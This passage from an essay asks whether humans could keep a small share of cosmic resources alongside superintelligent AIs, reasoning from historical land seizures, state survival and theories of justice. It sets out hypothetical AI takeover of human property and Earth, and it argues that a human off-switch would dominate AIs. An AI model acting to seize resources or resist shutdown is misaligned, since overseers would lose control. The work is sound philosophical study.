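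Courts later valued the Black Hills at $17.1 million as of 1877. The 1880 census put all property in the United States at about $44 billion, so the country broke its treaty with the Sioux for land worth about 0.04% of its wealth. The nation hardly needed the gold, but a prospector could hope to make a fortune, and the government found it easier to abandon the Sioux than to keep restraining its own citizens. An AI that owned a single star would be in much the same position as the prospectors, with a lot to gain from taking humans' resources, and richer AIs would face the government's choice between restraining it and abandoning the humans.

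The Black Hills are only one case, and settlers took most Indigenous land because they wanted to farm it. But the case shows that low value stops protecting a holding once the value rises.

### States that died and states that survived

Recognized states have done better, at least recently. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point.

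There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so each faced a yearly risk of about 0.5%. That gives a half-life of around 135 years. Violent deaths of states have been very rare since 1945. If there have been five in 80 years, among an average of 150 states, the yearly risk is about 0.04% and the half-life is about 1,700 years. That risk is much lower, but still far too high for a holding meant to last billions of years.

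*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), a statistical study of how long states last, found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because neither rival could credibly promise to leave the buffer alone and each feared that the other would take it first. Poland, for example, disappeared from the map for over a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves. Humans living among competing AIs could be in a similar position, even if the AIs had little use for Earth except to keep it from one another.

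Trade wasn't enough to protect weak states either. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern states that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. According to Fazal, Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never established diplomatic missions there, and often went on to invade. This is some evidence against the hope that ordinary contracts would keep humans safe from AIs, though the regions also differed in other ways.

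Monaco and Liechtenstein seem to support the optimist. Each has about 40,000 people, who are among the richest in the world. Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868, and Monaco relies on France for its defence.

Europe's rich small states are the survivors of a much larger group. In the late eighteenth century the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 largely self-governing territories. By 1815 there were about 40 German states, and of the small ones only Luxembourg and Liechtenstein are independent today. A rich, defenceless state that survives may still have to accept its neighbour's terms, as Monaco has. France annexed Monaco in 1793, held it until 1814, and acquired most of its land in 1861. In 1962 France set up customs controls around Monaco in a dispute over taxes, and the next year Monaco agreed that France could tax many of the French citizens living there.

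### Why conquest became rare

In *State Death*, Fazal attributes the rarity of violent state death mainly to a norm against conquest that took hold after the Second World War. Some governments follow the norm because they want no more territory, and others because they fear punishment or think border disputes lead to wars. Protection by larger states is part of this explanation because the norm needs enforcement. Fazal argues that the United States did much of the enforcing, and that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

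Formal recognition as a state may matter less than this suggests. In *How States Die*, Lemke also counts unrecognized territories that govern themselves, such as Somaliland. Reviewing the book, Kristian Gleditsch reports that the norm appears to have lowered death rates even more for these territories than for recognized states. He finds the results more consistent with a society of states that follows rules than with the view that power alone decides which states survive.

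Conquest has also become less profitable. Trade gives countries access to each other's resources without a war, and nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more dangerous. Much of Monaco's wealth comes from residents and bank deposits that could leave if France annexed it. Humans who owned stars would have less of this protection, because an AI that seized the stars would get their energy and matter even if the owners left.

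Low value alone does not seem to keep territory safe. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice about the political scientist's book *Taking Territory*, reports that large conquests have waned since 1945 but small, targeted seizures have persisted. A likely reason is that a small piece of land is also worth little to its potential defenders. Humans' small share of cosmic resources could be vulnerable for the same reason.

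Russia's invasion of Ukraine has put the norm under strain. The Carnegie Endowment (August 2025) still called it highly resilient. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) examines how more powerful revisionist states, among other developments, could destabilize present borders. Even if the norm is resilient, it is only about 80 years old and depends on the continued support of states strong enough to break it.

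### Parks and an isolated island

Forests and animals can't bargain, fight or sue, so protected areas depend entirely on what people choose to leave alone. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues looked for every legal change that had shrunk a protected area, abolished it or weakened its protection. They searched archives systematically in some countries, including the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, and relied on less complete records elsewhere.

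Researchers found 3,749 cutbacks to protected areas in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Of these, 2,705 loosened an area's rules, 698 reduced its size and 346 ended its protection. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, equal to roughly 2.5% of the land they now protect. Most protection has therefore held so far, although many protected areas are young and 78% of the cutbacks came after 2000.

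Some changes did little harm. Of the 269 in the United States, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that let Native American tribes gather plants in national parks if this had no significant ecological effect. But among the changes worldwide whose cause is known, 62% were made to allow mines, dams, roads, industrial farming and other large projects. In the tropics, large areas near population centres were the most likely to lose protection. Earth would similarly be more exposed than a distant galaxy, because AIs' industry would start here.

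The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska shows how persistence can wear down a guarantee. Golden Kroner and colleagues count 114 failed proposals over 30 years to allow oil and gas development there before Congress approved it in 2017. If a guarantee has a 99% chance of surviving each attempt, it has only about a 31% chance of surviving 115 of them:

0.99¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.31

North Sentinel Island is a more hopeful example. It belongs to India's Andaman Islands, and its people, who probably number between 50 and 200, defend it with bows and arrows against almost everyone who lands. India bans visits and patrols the surrounding sea. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India did not retaliate. By leaving the island alone, India gives up about 60 square kilometres, or one fifty-thousandth of its land, which is a far larger share than the billionth of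 an AI's resources that humans might need.

Other Andaman islanders fared worse. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when the British founded a prison colony on their land in 1858. Disease and violence killed nearly all of them, and the group now has only about fifty members. The British wanted a harbour, which North Sentinel lacks, and coral reefs make it hard to land there. The island's low value and difficult coast probably protected its people long before Indian law did.

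The law still matters, because fishermen and missionaries have reasons to land on North Sentinel that the Indian state doesn't share. India has restrained them more successfully than the United States restrained its gold miners. But nobody expects to make a fortune on the island, so India hasn't had to keep its promise under the same pressure.

### What separated those who kept their property

The table compares what each weak party held with what the stronger side had.

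| Weak party | Size of its holding beside the stronger side's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous nations in the contiguous United States | Most of the country's present land | Lost about 94% |
| Sioux in the Black Hills | 0.04% of American wealth | Lost within three years of the gold find |
| Monaco beside France | About 0.3% of French output | Independent, but partly on French terms |
| North Sentinel islanders | 0.002% of India's land | Left alone |
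| Humans on Earth beside an AI with 4 × 10²⁰ stars | Sunlight worth 10⁻³⁰ of the total | Unknown |

The last row gives the optimist's best reply to these histories. Settlers gained most of a country, but an AI with billions of galaxies would add almost nothing to its resources by taking Earth's sunlight. No conqueror in history has had so little to gain relative to what it already held.

Among the cases that did happen, though, the relative size of a holding is a poor guide to who kept it. The Black Hills were a smaller prize for the United States than Monaco would be for France, yet the United States took them. It mattered more whether anyone within reach badly wanted the holding, and whether the stronger side restrained those who did. The Sioux were safe until 1874 because few outsiders wanted the hills, and for another year because the army kept the miners out. They lost the land after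 the army stopped doing so.

The weak holders who kept their property also tended to live under rules that strong parties upheld for their own reasons. If France annexed Monaco, it would weaken the respect for borders that France relies on too. The Sioux had a treaty, but only the United States could enforce it, and breaking it did not endanger any American's land.

The optimist's reply is strong if a single, patient AI has already spread across many galaxies, controls its own copies and successors, and has some reason to leave people alone. Such an AI would have no other AIs to restrain. The reply is much weaker while many AIs are competing near the Sun, because Earth is then a large part of what any of them could soon own, and an AI that wanted to spare it would have to hold back all the others.

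The pessimist can answer that none of these gaps in power is nearly as large as the one between humans and a superintelligence. The Sioux defeated Custer's troops at the Little Bighorn in 1876, and even the North Sentinel islanders benefit from the sympathy of other humans. People might be unable to resist an AI or appeal to its sympathy. Once one side is certain to win, a larger gap may not change the outcome much, and it would make humans easier to guard and so less of a threat. But it could also make a loss much harder to reverse.

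Weak parties have often had a chance to recover what they lost. About half of the states destroyed by force since 1816 later came back, and resistance by their people was an important predictor of which ones did. Governments later reversed 24% of the changes to protected areas. The Sioux still exist as a people and still claim the Black Hills. Recovery was possible because people survived and the land remained, which would not be the case if an AI killed everyone and turned Earth into machines.

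## Whether plenty makes fairness unnecessary

Suppose humans keep a billionth of the cosmic endowment for as long as they want it, nobody is hungry, and every person owns fifty stars. Anyone who still called the division unfair would have to explain what was wrong with it. According to one old theory, nothing could be wrong with it, because rules about who owns what exist only to deal with shortage.

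### When property would be pointless

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines a world where nature gives everyone whatever they could want without any work. He argues that people there would never have thought of property, because if someone took what you were holding, you could just pick up another as good. By justice he means mainly the rules of property, and he thinks these rules bind people only because they are useful.

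He finds the same pattern in ordinary life. There was enough air and water for everyone, so people did not claim them as private property, and in fertile countries with few inhabitants they treated land the same way. But such abundance can end. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives the example of fresh air and clean water, which raised no question of fair distribution before the industrial revolution. Nobody owns distant galaxies today either, but only because nobody can reach them.

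The cosmic endowment doesn't meet Hume's condition. In his example there is more of everything than anyone could want, but the stars within reach are finite, and an agent with linear values could use them all. Some things, such as Earth, also can't be replaced if they are lost.

Hume also thought that extreme want suspends the rules of property, so that after a shipwreck nobody commits a crime by seizing whatever will save their life. If AIs' early competition near the Sun left people starving, those people could, under Hume's view, take what they needed, no matter how many stars the AIs had promised them for later.

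In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) builds on Hume's account and uses "circumstances of justice" to mean the conditions under which people need principles for dividing things. Under these conditions, people live in the same territory, have different aims and make conflicting claims. Resources are moderately scarce, neither so abundant that cooperation is unnecessary nor so scarce that it must fail.

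For Rawls, resources are scarce when the benefits of cooperation "fall short of the demands men put forward". One claimant who wants everything can therefore keep resources scarce, however many galaxies there are. The claimant need not be selfish, since Rawls observes that saints' ideals can conflict as badly as any other interests.

Questions of justice could arise even if everyone were satisfied with what they owned. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, argues that disagreement is enough to raise them, even without a conflict of interests. Two people may both want a bridge over a river but disagree about how to build it. Humans and AIs might likewise disagree about whether anyone may create suffering minds in distant galaxies, and they would need a just way to settle it.

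### Creatures who own things by permission

Rawls lists another condition, that the parties have similar enough powers that none can dominate the rest. Humans and a superintelligence would not meet this condition.

Hume had imagined a case without this rough equality, in which a species of rational creatures lived among humans but was too weak in body and mind ever to resist or make anyone feel its resentment. He thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see Indians the same way, and had then thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

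If Hume is right, humans could accuse a superintelligence of cruelty but never of injustice. Critics doubt that the charge of cruelty would protect humans. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, finds that in Hume's account people can sympathize with any creature that suffers but mostly help those close to them, and that Hume doesn't consider this a vice. Hume recognizes some duties to help, such as a parent's, but he treats great generosity to strangers as admirable rather than required.

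Another objection is that Hume's argument covers only goods and contracts. His contemporary Thomas Reid pointed out in *Morals* that one person can also wrong another by injuring their body, family, liberty or reputation. Reid thought that if only two people lived on Earth, without laws or society, one could still wrong the other. So even if plenty made property pointless, an AI could still wrong people by confining them in comfort or altering their minds against their will.

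Hume's view also seems to leave out the people who most need justice. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, Sugden (2021) discusses the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's objection to theories that treat justice as an arrangement for mutual advantage. In Sugden's summary, Vanderschraaf calls people vulnerable if they can't contribute by their own efforts to what cooperation produces. He argues that a theory which denies them the benefits of justice isn't a proper theory of justice. Such people are a minority today, but nearly all humans might be among them once AIs could do every job better and more cheaply.

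Scholars disagree about how far Hume deserves this criticism. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Hope (2010) argues that Hume doesn't make mutual advantage one of those circumstances. According to *Hume on Resentment*, the passage about weak creatures limits justice to a society of rough equals.

Estlund offers a way to accept Hume's observations without accepting his conclusion. He separates the conditions in which people would adopt rules of justice from the conditions in which the standard of justice applies. The strongest party may do better without rules, so rules that protect the weak may never emerge, but that doesn't make the strongest party's conduct just. On this view, Hume helps explain why an AI might never recognize human property, but he doesn't show that humans would have no claim to it.

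Rawls likewise denies that dividing goods by what each party can win through threats is a conception of justice. In an example he discusses, Matthew, a trumpeter, and Luke, a pianist, must divide their practice evenings. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers silence. One theory of bargaining gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17 because Matthew minds the noise less. If humans won a share of the stars by threatening to delay an AI's probes for a month, the size of that share would reflect how much trouble they could cause, so it wouldn't show whether the share was fair.

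### "Enough, and as good"

Nobody owns the stars yet, which also raises the question of how an AI could come to own them. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people acquire unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. In his example, a man who takes a long drink from a river wrongs nobody, because a whole river is left.

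Locke says that someone who leaves as much as another person can use does as good as take nothing. An AI that took all but a billionth of the endowment might pass this test for most people, since few could use fifty stars each. But a billionth would not be enough for people who wanted very long lives or vast numbers of descendants, because they could use far more.

Whether the remainder is "as good" depends partly on where it is. If the billionth that the AI left included the whole Milky Way, humans would have every star that anyone now alive could plausibly hope to visit. If it were the same number of stars five billion light years away, the AI would have taken the Sun and the Earth, and the remainder would be useless to people who couldn't survive the journey. The two remainders are equal in quantity, but only the first is "as good" if location counts.

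Reid's account of property would protect people's homes more directly. He compares the Earth to a public theatre, where anyone may take an empty seat but may not remove someone who already has one. By that rule, an AI wouldn't be allowed to evict people from Earth, even if it left them plenty of room elsewhere.

The test is hardest to pass if "as good" also covers opportunity. Before the AI acts, anyone with fast enough probes could claim any star within reach, but afterwards humans can claim only what the AI has left. Robert Nozick noticed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if losing the chance to claim things counts as a harm, nobody may acquire anything from a finite supply. The last person to take something leaves others with nothing to claim, so that act is forbidden. The person before them then leaves others with nothing they may claim, so that act is forbidden too, and so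 on back to the first claim.

Nozick therefore preferred a weaker condition, that taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. An AI that took other galaxies would easily meet this condition if people could never have reached them without it. Hillel Steiner and other left-libertarians prefer a stronger condition, that everyone has a claim to an equal share of natural resources. A single AI that took all but a billionth of those resources would fall far short of this condition, since it would hold about eight billion billion times as much as each person.

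### Is having enough all that matters?

Hume favoured equal shares in one respect, writing that whenever people depart from equality, the poor lose more satisfaction than the rich gain. He still rejected equality, because enforcing it would require a tyrant and would discourage work. But his argument for equality would give humans little support against an AI, because a person with fifty stars may gain almost nothing from another one. An AI that values each additional star as much as the last, or a digital mind that benefits more than a person from the same resources, could gain a great deal.

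In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt argues that equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is that each person has enough. He imagines ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units are divided equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, while an unequal division can save eight.

Frankfurt's "enough" means more than enough to survive. People have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content, even if they might be better off with more. On this view, if fifty stars are enough for someone, it doesn't matter morally that an AI has 400 billion billion.

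The view that only having enough matters is probably the best philosophical support for the argument from abundance. It combines the claim that it matters whether people have enough with the claim that nothing else about the distribution matters. Paula Casal pointed out in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) that one can accept the first claim without the second. Suppose a windfall reaches a group of people who all have enough, and one of them keeps all of it. Nobody needed the money, yet the others could reasonably ask why that person should have it. The galaxies are a windfall of this kind, since nobody made them.

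Frankfurt could answer that the others should be asking what they need for their own lives instead of looking at someone else's wealth. He thought concern with equality distracts people from that question. Defenders of equality also face an objection from Derek Parfit. If inequality is bad in itself, destroying nearly all of the AI's stars would make things better in one respect, even though it would help nobody.

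Some egalitarians avoid Parfit's objection by caring more about how people relate to one another than about what they own. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim for a society in which nobody oppresses anyone else and people treat each other as equals. Someone who takes this view would care about the terms on which humans held their billionth of the resources.

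### Living well at another's pleasure

Philip Pettit developed an account of such terms in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere at will in the other's choices, even if they never do. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still dominated, because the master could give one at any time.

Suppose a woman's father gives her $10 million a year. He has never refused her anything, but he can stop the payments at any time, for any reason, and she has no other income. Most people in her position would be careful about whom they married and what they said about their father in public. On Pettit's account, she would be unfree even if she never worried about it and her father never thought of stopping. Doubling the allowance wouldn't change that, but a trust fund that paid her half as much by legal right would make her freer.

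Humans who kept their stars only as long as an AI allowed it would be in her position. This complaint would apply even if the AI were so reliably kind that they ran no risk of losing their share. Hume's weak creatures also own things only by permission. Hume concludes that justice does not apply to them, while Pettit holds that such dependence is itself the wrong.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that how free people are depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. If the father is certain never to stop the payments, his daughter can do everything she could do with a fortune of her own. The objection has some force, especially if an AI's kindness were certain. But it leaves out that many people would mind having to rely on a favour for things they thought were theirs.

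Pettit thinks power doesn't dominate people if they share control over how its holder uses it, for instance through laws, courts and elections. A superintelligence that could defy any law would fail this condition. Giving humans more stars wouldn't help, since they would keep any share, whether half of the endowment or a billionth, only as long as the AI allowed it. If Pettit is right, it matters a great deal whether anything besides its own goodwill restrains the AI, and the size of the human share may matter little.

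### When humans are the stronger side

For some time, humans may own nearly everything and be able to switch off any digital mind. They could then use the argument from abundance themselves, telling digital minds not to complain about owning nothing because there will soon be plenty for all.

Early digital minds might closely resemble Hume's weak creatures. Humans who denied them justice for being weak would have no answer if stronger AIs later used the same argument against humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources by bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right". They add that people have used similar defences of privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

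One test of whether a rule is unfair to digital minds is whether it would be acceptable if it applied to humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births. Limits on copying digital minds therefore need not be unfair discrimination.

Such limits would matter a great deal if every mind had a claim to an equal share. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a star like the Sun could run 10²⁵ digital minds. If every star ran that many, each mind's share of the power would be

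(3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) / 10²⁵ = 38 watts

That is less than a human body needs, so an equal division would starve every biological human. Anyone who uses equal shares to argue against a single greedy AI would have to explain what happens when there are trillions of trillions of other claimants.

Digital minds might need very little to have enough by Frankfurt's standard, but a rich world could still leave many of them with less than that. Shulman and Bostrom describe how companies might delete a digital mind as soon as a newer version could earn more on the same hardware. A mature mind that could have lived for centuries might then run for only a short time, and it could have a strong claim to the resources needed to extend its life.

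Designers might also make digital minds that are content with whatever humans give them. Such a mind might have enough by Frankfurt's standard, but on Pettit's account its owner would still dominate it, having chosen even its contentment. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be permissible to preserve human property and privileges in a compromise, particularly if digital minds endorsed it. They compare this to the expensive support that societies give the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family. But they also ask whether engineering that endorsement would be objectionable, as many people would find it if parents did the same to their children.

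A switch that let humans shut down any AI at will would keep AIs from dominating humans, but it would raise the same problem for the AIs, which would survive only as long as humans allowed. To prevent either side from dominating the other, humans and AIs would need laws that bound them both and that neither could change or ignore on its own.
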